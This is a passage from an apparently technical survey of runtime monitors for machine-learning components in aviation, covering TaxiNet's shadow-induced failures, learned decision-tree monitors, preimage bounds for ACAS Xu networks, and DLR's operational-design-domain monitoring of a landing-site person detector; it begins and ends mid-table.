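| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m | the aircraft veered off at about 1,350 to 1,500 m |
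| Starting distance from the centre line | up to 8 m either side | some failures when starting far out |
| Starting heading | up to 30 degrees either side | some failures at extreme angles |

Each run lasted 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane, which drew the camera images and computed how the aircraft moved along a runway. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers chose the ranges so that this was always possible.

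VerifAI does not only record whether a run passed. It also computes a margin. If *d(t)* is the distance from the line at time *t*, the margin for this rule is

*ρ = max over t₀ ≤ 10 s of [ min over t ≥ t₀ of (1.5 − |d(t)|) ]*.

An aircraft that stays within 0.6 m from the tenth second onward has a margin of at least 0.9 m. If it instead swings out to 4 m just before the end, the margin is −2.5 m, because the swing comes after every possible starting time *t₀*. A safe run with a small margin came close to failing, so a search can try more cases like it.

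### Tracing failures to a shadow

Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 random cases. The aircraft met the rule in only 55.2% of them and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Dim light was the obvious explanation for the early-morning failures. The researchers used the airport map to explain the failures at around 1,450 m, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

The network's fluctuations on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the picture at 2 pm is still bright and the network did very well at noon, when it is brightest. The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Under cloud the shadow is much fainter. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real runway,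 and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

They also reran failing cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the rule every time, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

Some of these conditions did not need a monitor after retraining. The researchers trained a new network on the same number of images, sampled from their own scenario program, and 82% of runs met the rule. A version trained on more evenly spread samples reached 83%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs. Performance no longer depended on time of day or cloud. The runway crossing remained a problem. After the researchers added extra images of it, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still strayed several metres. A list of conditions to monitor therefore applies to only one version of a network, and an alarm for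 clear afternoons would be a nuisance on the retrained one.

### Turning runs into examples

The 2021 study aimed to generate the monitor automatically. It loosened the limit from 1.5 m to 2.5 m and used 500 simulations. Turning those runs into a rule that could operate on an aircraft takes several steps.

The first is projection, which removes every signal that the aircraft could not observe or trust in service. One such signal is the true distance from the centre line, which the simulator supplies exactly. The tutorial slides also give the examples of leaving out the camera when it rains and always leaving out temperature. Designers can also add computed signals, such as a smoothed satellite position or the recent change in heading.

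Torfah and colleagues suggest basing TaxiNet's monitor on weather and time of day, and leaving out both the camera images and the network's estimates. Their general reason is that a monitor should avoid signals that come from unreliable hardware or tend to be unreliable in the situation at hand. When an image leads TaxiNet to a wrong answer, a second learned component that reads the same image could easily fail at the same time. Shadows don't affect a clock, but time of day and cloud cover are only proxies for a shadow that the image would show directly.

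The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived checks the network's estimates, so it can catch a dangerous estimate whatever the cause. A monitor of weather and time can hand over control before the first bad estimate, but only for causes that appeared in the simulations.

Next, the researchers cut each run into short windows that can begin at any moment, because a monitor trained on whole runs might depend too much on how each run started or on events that no longer matter. The right window length depends on the hazard. TaxiNet recovers from a small patch of skid marks but can leave the runway on a long one, so the monitor needs enough history to tell the two apart.

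The researchers then labelled each window safe or unsafe according to what happened after it. They could look ahead in simulation, but the true position is unavailable during operation. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) also addresses this difficulty. For a window ending at step 20, the researchers skipped the next five steps and checked steps 26 to 35. If the rule held in at least eight of those ten steps, they counted the window as safe, so a brief violation did not make it unsafe. The five skipped steps give the fallback time to act, and designers should set that gap by how long the fallback takes.

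Two windows can contain the same time, cloud and position, yet one aircraft stays on the line and the other does not. This happens because the simulator varies a little or because projection removed the signal that distinguished the windows. The cautious solution is to label both unsafe, much as the backward analysis treated a group of indistinguishable positions as dangerous if one of them was. Another solution is to average their margins. Torfah and colleagues expect the cautious solution to produce very conservative monitors when the data are noisy.

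### Learning a small rule

Torfah and colleagues advise against having a program search for a rule that reproduces every label, because the labels are noisy and there are too many possible readings. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, six cloud types, four rain levels, eight starting positions and a yes-or-no flag for skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. The 500 simulations could start in at most 8% of these combinations.

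Instead, they used a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is it after noon?" and "Is the sky clear?". A tree can ignore a few odd cases, and an engineer can read it and object to it. The researchers also biased the training toward false alarms, so that the monitor missed fewer dangerous situations.

To illustrate the weighting, suppose 100 windows have the same answers to all the tree's questions, and 10 of them are unsafe. With equal weights, raising no alarm for the group produces 10 errors and raising one produces 90, so the tree raises none. If a missed danger counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the 10 missed dangers count as 100 errors, more than the 90 false alarms, so the tree raises the alarm. The monitor then catches all 10 dangers, but nine in ten of its alarms in that group are false.

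### The two monitors that came out

The first monitor received only conditions that stay fixed during a run: the weather, the time of day, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer when thick cloud hid the shadow. Without a monitor, the aircraft left the runway in most simulations of those clear afternoons. The tree thus identified the conditions that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand, although the shadow was not one of its inputs.

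Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centre line. The monitor could not detect the skid marks from any combination of weather and time. The researchers added skid marks to its signals and lengthened its window to ten steps. After ten steps over skid marks, the new monitor raised an alarm and switched to the fallback, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. It switched back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed the marks.

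These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of safety. Torfah and colleagues show example runs in which the aircraft strays less with the monitors than without, but they give no rates of missed dangers or false alarms. Their fallback was a simple program that imitated a human driver, whereas a pilot who has been looking elsewhere needs time to take over. The main rule is also based on little data. The scenario program gives each run a one-in-nine chance of a clear sky, and half of those runs fall in the afternoon, so about 28 of the 500 simulations would have been clear afternoons.

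The 2020 study had included a skid mark among its conditions, but the researchers dropped it because its effect was negligible. A year later, in a second test, a long run of skid marks sent the aircraft off the runway. The two findings may be compatible, since the first test superimposed a single mark and the second involved a region that hid the line, and the networks may have differed. But a designer who had stopped after the first test would have removed skid marks from the list of conditions to monitor.

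It is also unclear how an aircraft would detect skid marks in service. The slides give the aircraft's current position as the extra input for the second monitor. That would work on a runway where the marks had been mapped, but the map would go out of date as later landings added more rubber.

### What more simulation cannot reveal

Such a search ranks only the conditions in the scenario program. The slides list choosing signals for monitors as an open problem, so the designer still has to choose them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) addresses the same choice using recorded data.

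The program always pointed the aircraft in roughly the same direction along the runway. An aircraft taxiing the other way would probably have its shadow in the picture at another time of day, perhaps in the morning. The program did not vary the date either, although the sun's path changes with the seasons. A monitor that had learned "clear afternoon" could therefore be wrong for the other direction or another season, and more runs of the same program would not reveal the error. An engineer who knew that the shadow was the cause could replace time of day with the angle between the sun and the aircraft's heading, which can be calculated from the date, the time and the aircraft's position. The tree cannot suggest that signal, which became an obvious choice only after the experiment with shadows switched off.

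The simulator limited which conditions the study could cover. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only at a setting of about 25% or more, so they did not sample lighter rain such as drizzle. The runs also did not include the dirt and water drops that collect on real cameras.

Within the conditions covered, the assurance is statistical. Torfah and colleagues describe it as "probably approximately correct", which means that with enough training data the monitor is very likely to be right on most of what it observes. If engineers tested a monitor on 500 fresh simulations and it missed no danger, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses danger in fewer than about 0.6% of runs, because at any higher rate at least one miss would probably have turned up. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, or 250 hours of simulated taxiing.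 Splitting the runs into shorter windows would not help, because windows from the same run resemble each other.

Such figures also assume that the weather in service matches the simulated weather. Clear afternoons make up about one in eighteen simulated runs. At a desert airport where four afternoons in five are clear and traffic is even through the day, the first monitor would stop TaxiNet for about 40% of daytime taxiing. The monitor might be just as accurate there as in simulation, but operators could well switch it off.

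Torfah and colleagues accept that their approach gives no absolute assurance. A monitor that never missed a danger would generally raise too many alarms, so they prefer to allow both misses and false alarms and penalise misses more heavily.

### Learning from the monitor's mistakes

In later work, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) search for the best monitor by counterexample-guided refinement and conformance testing. In refinement, engineers run a candidate monitor in the simulated system, collect the cases where it misses a danger or raises a false alarm, and add them to the training data for the next candidate. Conformance testing compares the monitor's verdicts with what happens in fresh runs. Repeating this process addresses the small number of runs and finds rare failures faster than random sampling would. It does not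 address conditions missing from the program, because every new counterexample comes from the same simulator.

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, shows how well this can work and how it can go wrong. Cluitmans applied a variant of the method to a simulated car that must not hit a parked one. The monitor received the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast each distance was shrinking, and the steering angle. It predicted one second ahead, and an alarm made the car brake. Cluitmans ran 50 rounds of refinement with 2,000 new simulations in each.

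When the car stayed in its lane and the monitor received as input whether both cars shared that lane, one question was enough and no collisions occurred. In a looser scenario, the collision rate fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds, while the alarm rate stayed steady. In the hardest scenario, where the car pulled out from a parking space behind the other one, the alarm rate climbed to nearly 100% in some of the later rounds, which made the monitor safe but useless. Cluitmans thinks the monitor was probably better near the start of the process, which suggests tracking both rates and keeping an earlier version if the alarm rate climbs too high.

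Part of the pressure toward more alarms lies in the definition of the domain. As Cluitmans restates it from the group's work, a sequence of observations *σ* lies inside the operational design domain only if

*for every system history τ that produces σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, the run τ·τ′ satisfies the safety rule.*

A sequence is excluded if even one in a thousand of its continuations is bad, so a perfect monitor would raise an alarm for it that is false 999 times in a thousand. Cluitmans notes that a designer might reasonably accept that one-in-a-thousand risk.

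The Berkeley group has also tried to reduce errors by training several trees and taking a majority vote. If five monitors were each wrong 10% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But trees trained on the same scenario program are unlikely to be independent, and all of them would miss any condition the program left out.

### Models of the system, and choosing between controllers

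Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, argue that a monitor learned only from observed signals needs many examples and often has low accuracy. They first use the simulator's full record to learn a model of the system's possible states, the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the sensor readings expected in each. A limited number of runs can't determine these probabilities exactly, so the model stores a range for each one. In operation, the monitor computes the risk of an accident under the worst values in those ranges and raises an alarm if it is too high.

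Skurka and colleagues prove that this monitor never reports less risk than the best possible monitor with the same observations, provided the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. They report that, with equal amounts of data, it was safer and more accurate than monitors learned directly from observations. However, the designer must list the states and the possible moves between them, and refining the probabilities will not add a state missing from that list, such as one for a hidden centre line.

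A condition monitor can also choose between controllers, rather than only stop the system. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a simulated car several learned controllers and a monitor that picks one according to weather, time of day and similar conditions. If the monitor rates none of them as reliable enough, it switches to a verified fallback. During training, the method repeatedly runs a controller in some set of conditions and records whether the car broke the safety rule. In two driving scenarios, this improved both safety and performance over methods that ignored the conditions.

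Their guarantee assumes that each controller's risk follows a logistic curve in a weighted sum of the conditions. If the hour entered as a single number, the modeled risk could only rise or only fall as the day went on. That would not fit TaxiNet, which failed in the early morning, did well before noon and did badly on clear afternoons. The designer would first have to split the day into periods, and to do that would need to know or suspect the pattern.

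Torfah, Cluitmans and Luque-Cerpa all tested their monitors in simulators. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) takes scenario tests from simulation to real vehicles, and a learned monitor needs a similar check outside simulation. A first version for TaxiNet would take little effort. A pilot could steer a real aircraft along the runway on a clear afternoon while the network only recorded its estimates, and engineers could see whether the errors grow as the shadow enters the image.

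## A collision-avoidance network with five inputs: tracing a requirement back through the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues traced TaxiNet's safety requirement back only as far as the network's outputs, because its inputs were images. When a network's inputs are a few numbers with a physical meaning, engineers can trace a requirement back through the network and calculate which inputs satisfy it. The usual example is a family of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

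ACAS Xu looks up each situation in a table of several gigabytes. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) calls the table impractical to store on board and describes how researchers compressed it into 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

Each network receives the remaining five quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. It has six hidden layers of 50 units and stores 13,305 numbers. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

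The networks became a standard benchmark after Katz and colleagues used them in 2017 to test Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks. They are small enough for many proofs to finish, and aviation experts can state requirements for them in numbers. For example, a network should not answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Such a proof shows whether a requirement holds for a range of inputs that somebody has already chosen, but a designer setting a monitor's limits needs to find the range itself.

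### A preimage worked by hand

Engineers usually compute the preimage (the inputs whose outputs lie in a chosen set *O*) within a bounded range of inputs *C*:

*f⁻¹(O) = { x in C : f(x) is in O }*.

Take a network with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. Both are ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The output is

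*f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)*,

and the system is safe when *f* is at least 0. Each unit is either on (passing its number) or off (giving 0), so the square of possible inputs divides into four pieces. In each piece *f* is a simple formula.

| First unit | Second unit | *f* | Safe part of the piece | Safe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2*x₂* | where *x₂* ≥ 0 | 0.5 |
| on | off | *x₁* + *x₂* | all of it | 1 |
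| off | off | 0 | all of it | 1 |
| off | on | *x₂* − *x₁* | only an edge | 0 |

The safe part covers 2.5 of the square's 4 units of area, or 62.5%. It consists of the upper half of the square, where *x₂* ≥ 0, and the triangle below it where *x₁* ≤ *x₂*. This shape is not convex, so a straight line between two safe points can pass through unsafe ones. For example, (−1, −1) and (1, 0) are both safe, but the point halfway between them, (0, −0.5), is unsafe, with *f* = −0.5.

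The simplest monitor sets a fixed upper and lower limit for each input, so the inputs it accepts form a box. The largest box that fits inside the safe part is the upper half, where *x₂* ≥ 0, which covers 80% of the safe part. This monitor needs only *x₂*, so a designer could leave *x₁* off the list, but the system would then fall back needlessly on a fifth of the safe inputs. A monitor that reads both inputs can test whether *x₂* ≥ 0 or *x₁* ≤ *x₂*, which rejects no safe input. The preimage therefore gives the limits and also shows how much monitoring each signal helps.

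The result can be sensitive to small changes in the requirement. In the third piece, *f* is exactly 0, so if the designer requires *f* to be at least 0.01 to leave a small margin, that whole quarter of the square no longer counts as safe, and the safe share falls from 62.5% to about 37%.

### Why the pieces multiply

Each unit switches between on and off along a line, and that line splits every piece it crosses in two. Two units produced four pieces, and *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so the upper limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces.

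The real number is much lower because there are few inputs. With five inputs, the first layer's 50 units can divide the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces. With 50 or more inputs, the same layer could produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. However, each of the five later layers can divide those pieces further.

An exact method has to go through the pieces. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on nine networks from a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Each network has only 21 hidden units and four inputs, one of which was held fixed. The method took 6,363 seconds on average, about an hour and three-quarters, and returned 131 pieces. An ACAS Xu network has 14 times as many units. Faster computers will not remove the difficulty, because the exact problem is #P-hard (*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi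 Safety Certificates*, 2026). It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

### Bounding the preimage from inside and outside

Most current tools compute an approximation instead. An under-approximation lies entirely inside the preimage, so a monitor can safely accept every input in it. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it violates the requirement. Inputs inside the over-approximation but outside the under-approximation remain undecided.

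The tools begin by replacing each unit's bent curve with straight lines above and below it. In the example, the number entering each unit lies between −2 and 2. Over that range, max(0, *z*) is never more than 0.5*z* + 1 and never less than *z*. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

*f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1*.

Wherever the right-hand side is at least 0, *f* must be too. The right-hand side is at least 0 in a triangle at the top of the square, and this triangle covers 27% of the safe part. Swapping the lines gives an over-approximation that rules out a triangle of the same size at the bottom, which leaves two-thirds of the square undecided.

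The tool next chooses a unit and treats its on and off cases separately. If it splits on the second unit, the off case leaves *f* = max(0, *x₁* + *x₂*), which is never negative, so the tool accepts that half of the square. In the on case, the bound becomes *f* ≥ 2*x₂*, so the tool accepts the part where *x₂* ≥ 0, and this single split recovers the whole preimage. If the tool had split on the first unit instead, it would still have certified only 27% with the same lines.

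In a large network, the order of the splits can determine whether the calculation finishes. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, compared ten rules for choosing which unit to split next in their tool PREMAP2. The best rules measured how much error the straight lines introduced at each unit. In tests that removed one improvement at a time, the new rules contributed more than any other change.

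A tool can also split the range of an input, for example into distances above and below 5 km. Zhang and colleagues found that on networks with few inputs, this usually took fewer splits than splitting on units, because one input split can settle several units at once. For images, splitting on units is better.

### How far the tools reach

The following results are for under-approximations, which a monitor needs in order to accept inputs. Coverage is the share of the preimage that the tool found.

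| Tool | Hidden units | Inputs | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method, climb and descent advice | 21 | 4, one fixed | 100% | 6,363 s |
| PREMAP, climb and descent advice | 21 | 4, one fixed | 91% | 10.8 s |
| PREMAP, simulated moon lander | 128 | 8 | 49% | stopped at 600 s |
| PREMAP2, simulated moon lander | 128 | 8 | 75% | 30 s |
| PREMAP2, simulated aircraft formation | 512 | 8 | 47% | 596 s |

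The moon-lander rows somewhat exaggerate the progress because Björklund and colleagues made both tools split on units. By splitting the inputs instead, PREMAP had already reached 75% on a lander controller of this size in 76 seconds or less. The table also shows how quickly the problem grows, since the newer tool hit its ten-minute limit with only eight inputs and 512 units.

In one PREMAP test, the other aircraft is up to 8,000 feet below and descending while the drone is level or climbing, so "clear of conflict" is the correct answer. In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP found six regions, together covering 90.8% of this scenario, in which the network always gives that answer. A monitor could store the regions as short lists of inequalities and switch to a fallback when the inputs fall outside them. Some of those switches could be unnecessary, because the network may also be right in much of the remaining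 9.2%.

Coverage normally counts every input as equally likely. If most real encounters happened in the uncovered 9.2%, the monitor would reject most of them despite its high coverage. PREMAP2 lets the user weight inputs by how likely or how dangerous they are, which makes the coverage figure more useful but requires a realistic estimate of the traffic.

Over-approximations tend to be easier to compute. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduced INVPROP, which uses the requirement on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network. In a test with a simple moving object, INVPROP computed which states lead to an obstacle up to ten steps later. It took 17.9 seconds and returned a region 1.46 times the size of the true one. The previous method took 42.9 seconds and returned a region about 4,000 times too large, so a monitor using it would have raised the alarm almost everywhere.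 INVPROP also handled networks with up to 167,000 units and 8,112 inputs.

With both approximations, a monitor can certify some points as outliers, certify others as familiar, and leave the rest undecided. Björklund and colleagues computed both in under ten seconds for a small network that separates familiar points from outliers in two dimensions, leaving only a thin band undecided. A certificate shows only how the network will classify a point, so its reliability depends on how well the network was trained on outliers.

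### Giving up exactness, or building it in

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents a sampling method for finding regions, modelled on random forests (collections of decision trees). The method guarantees only with high confidence that a region contains few bad inputs and that the regions miss little of the preimage. It scales further than exact methods, but a monitor based on it may accept a few inputs it should reject.

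Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, instead train a model whose preimages are easy to compute. The model has several centres. For each one it applies a rising function to the distance between the input and the centre, adds a constant, and then takes the smallest result:

*F(x) = min over r of [ βᵣ + φᵣ(distance from centre r) ]*.

Suppose there is one input and two centres, one at 0 with constant 0 and the other at 10 with constant 5, and both functions square the distance. Then *F* is at most 9 for inputs within 3 of the first centre or within 2 of the second, so from −3 to 3 and from 8 to 12. With more inputs the ranges become ellipsoids, and they remain ellipsoids even if the rising functions are neural networks.

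The rules for a monitor would then be exact and short. Hess and Feuerriegel point out that the rules are exact for the learned model, which may differ from the truth. They prove that a large enough model of this kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the proof does not give the number of centres a collision-avoidance table would need.

### Keeping the table for the hard regions

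Since the original table still exists, designers can use it as the fallback. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed such a hybrid for ACAS Xu, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how it works. The table's grid values divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a verification tool computes which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it and compares them with the table's.

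Suppose the table advises "clear of conflict" at some corners of a box and "weak left" at others. If the network can give only those two advisories inside the box, the system may use it there. If the network could also advise "strong right" anywhere in the box, the designers mark the box as unverified and keep its table entries on board. In flight, the monitor finds the box that contains the current inputs, then calls the table if that box is marked unverified and the network otherwise.

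This monitor's limits are the easiest to justify of any so far, because each follows from a completed proof. The fallback is also immediate and needs no human. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that in the first such system the network took up more memory than the remaining table entries. Most of the multi-gigabyte table was therefore no longer needed. Later work organized the evidence for the hybrid into a certification argument for AS6983, a forthcoming aviation standard.

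The system may not need a network at all. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the table into diagrams of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share storage. The compressed table gives exactly the same answers as the original, whereas they say that networks inherently introduce approximation errors. If the compressed table fits on the aircraft, the designer no longer has to monitor for disagreement between the table and a network. This option is available only because a table of correct answers already existed.

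### What remains on the list after the proof

The hybrid's proof shows that the network agrees with the table, but whether a collision occurs also depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice. Engineers call a statement about a network's answers an open-loop property, and a statement about the whole sequence of advice, movement and new advice a closed-loop property.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) tested the closed loop by working backward from collisions through the network's advice and the aircraft's movement. Even assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to each advisory, ideal turns and another aircraft that flies straight, the analysis found encounters that end in a collision. The result applies to an early prototype of the compressed networks, so it does not show that the table or a later system is unsafe. But it does show that years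 of proofs about individual outputs had not settled the most important question, whether following the network's advice prevents collisions.

The favourable assumptions also provide the next entries on the list. An example with two aircraft approaching each other at 200 m/s gives a rough idea of their importance.

| Assumption | Example of a violation | Effect | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
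| The drone turns at the advised rate | 2 degrees per second instead of 3 | a 30-degree turn takes 5 s longer, during which the gap can close by up to 1 km | measured turn rate |
| The response is immediate | the remote pilot reacts after 5 s | the turn starts 1 km closer | time from advisory to first movement |
| The sensors are accurate | a direction error of 1 degree at 10 km | the other aircraft appears 175 m to the side | disagreement between two sensors |
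| The other aircraft flies straight | it turns towards the drone | the advised turn may lead into its path | change in its track |

None of these appears in a preimage computation. The network receives the other aircraft's reported position, so after a sensor error it may give advice that suits the reported position rather than the actual one. The input would still fall inside a verified box, so the monitor would not raise an alert.

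### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can try to verify the closed loop under explicit assumptions and then monitor those assumptions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for the common case in which no sensor directly shows whether an assumption holds. Each monitor outputs a probability that its assumption holds, and a formula combines these probabilities into a single confidence value that the proof still applies.

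The tests used two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In the first, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the second, an underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. The proof for the underwater vehicle assumes that its position and heading lie in the region where verification succeeded, and that its movements and sensor readings fit the model used in the proof.

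The first monitor for the vehicle keeps many guesses of its position and heading. It moves them according to the model and gives more weight to those that match the sensor readings. Its confidence is the share of the weight that lies inside the verified region. The second monitor checks whether the last four observations are consistent with the model. In about a third of the runs, a fin jammed, which violated the second assumption.

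The researchers then calibrated each monitor so that when its output is 80%, the assumption holds in about 80% of cases. The simplest way they combine the monitors is to multiply the two outputs, so two outputs of 90% give 81%. The product is the correct probability that both assumptions hold if they are independent. If instead each has a 60% chance of holding and they never fail together, the chance that both hold is 20%, but the product is 36%.

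The following table gives the chance that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe moment than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or current state only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fit to the model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped for the car. For the underwater vehicle, the gain over the better single monitor was small, and the data came from only 194 runs. Even the best-scoring monitor ranks nearly one pair in five wrongly, which is too weak for a system that has to prevent collisions alone. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest studying such monitors as a way to give early warning rather than to make the final decision.

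They also tuned the monitors to avoid overconfidence. Before tuning, the product overstated the underwater vehicle's chance of safety by up to 18 percentage points, and afterward it no longer overstated it. For the car, the largest overstatement stayed at about 18 points because one of the two monitors remained overconfident in its highest readings.

The check on the assumptions is more useful to someone writing a monitoring list. When the assumptions failed, the car reached the top in only 18% of cases and the vehicle stayed safe in only 6%, so violations predicted failure well. A designer can test any proposed entry the same way, by simulating the system with that assumption broken. If most runs still end safely, the entry will mainly produce false alarms.

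### Pictures and text

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that formal methods can handle either a limited number of units or a limited number of changing inputs. Zhang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits illustrate the second limit. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel could vary slightly around its original value. Raising the permitted variation from 0.06 to 0.07, on a scale of 0 to 1, widened each pixel's range by 17% but increased the volume of possible images by tens of orders of magnitude. PREMAP needed one further split and about 3 seconds at 0.06, and 40 regions and 29 seconds at 0.07. At 0.09, it needed 563 regions and six minutes to cover 75% of the preimage.

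The later PREMAP2 handles convolutional networks, the usual type for images. On 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, it reached its 90% target within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP. But only a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels could change, and the rest stayed fixed. This is useful for analyzing a sticker or a sunbeam on one known photograph, but it doesn't cover a camera on a moving aircraft, where every pixel changes in every frame.

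An engineer can read an edge of an ACAS Xu region as a distance or a speed and turn it into a limit. With images, even if more computing power made an exact preimage possible, it would not give the designer a list of conditions, because each edge of a region in pixel space is a weighted sum of thousands of brightness values.

For text, this calculation is hard even to set up. The tools described here only work on requirements written as inequalities on the network's outputs, such as one advisory scoring higher than the others. "Do not reveal the password" can't be written this way because there are countless ways to reveal it. Text inputs are also separate words, so they have no continuous range to split, as distances and speeds do. A language model that reads 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

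## A camera that looks for people during landing: from planned operation to monitored conditions

When a network's input is a picture, a preimage doesn't give designers a usable list of conditions, so most projects start from the planned operation and write the list by hand. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) did this for an air taxi that uses a camera to check its landing site for people. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the conditions, built the monitors and tested them in flight.

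In the planned operation, the air taxi approaches a vertiport, a small landing site for aircraft that take off vertically. A network searches the pictures from a downward-facing camera for people. If it finds anyone, the aircraft must not land there. If it misses a person, the aircraft may land on them. A false detection delays the aircraft, which is harmless as long as it can wait or land elsewhere.

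### Conditions for the aircraft and for the network

The team followed EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, which distinguishes two sets of conditions. The operational domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the whole system, in line with a written description of the planned operation. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the AI component. It gives the range and distribution of each parameter, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

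| Condition | Range for the aircraft | Range for the network | Signal that the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | satellite altitude minus the terrain height on a map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | velocity from a flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45 to +45 degrees | −10 to +10 degrees | the aircraft's attitude |
| Place | the airfield at Cochstedt | four overlapping zones on the airfield | satellite position |
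| Light and weather | daylight, good weather | no range of its own | four properties of the picture |

Torens and colleagues set the network's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. They planned to collect pictures between 20 and 50 m. They chose the speed range because their drones usually fly at those speeds and the first pictures were sharp. The angle range is an estimate of how far a fixed camera tilts when the drone accelerates or brakes. The zones limit the background to plain airfield, because grass, trees, streets and cars would make the network's task harder.

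The aircraft's ranges are wider than the network's, so the designer also has to decide what happens when the aircraft is outside the network's ranges. An air taxi has to descend through the last 20 m to land, and nobody should rely on this network at those heights. If someone walks onto the pad when the aircraft is 15 m up, a pilot or another sensor has to detect them.

Torens, Schirmer and Durak, in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, suggest keeping several person detectors, each trained on pictures from a different height, and switching between them. Each detector's domain is a list of yes-or-no tests, all of which must pass. At every step, a program works out which states could come next and activates enough detectors that, whichever state occurs, at least one will be inside its domain, unless no detector covers that state.

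Writing the domains this way also makes gaps easy to find. In their example, a laser altimeter works up to 30 m and 15 m/s, and a satellite altimeter works from 15 to 1,000 m and up to 10 m/s. An aircraft at 100 m flying at 12 m/s is outside both domains, so neither altimeter's reading would count as valid.

### From a condition on the aircraft to a condition on the picture

A limit such as "between 20 and 50 m" describes the flight, but the network receives only pixels. Engineers therefore also need to know how the limit affects the image, so that they can collect and check suitable training data.

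The effect of geometric conditions such as altitude can be calculated. An object of width *W* at distance *D* is about *f·W/D* pixels across in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a person half a metre wide is about 25 pixels across from 20 m, 10 from 50 m and 6 from 80 m. The upper altitude limit therefore sets the minimum width, in pixels, at which a person may appear.

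In their study of runway detection, Dario and colleagues follow Cappi and others in using projection matrices to calculate where the runway appears in the picture from the aircraft's position and attitude. Their approach cone has six parameters. The following table gives rough equivalents in the picture for a 45 m wide runway and a camera with *f* = 1,000 that points along the aircraft's nose. The positions assume that the wings are level.

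| Condition on the aircraft | Condition on the picture |
|---|---|
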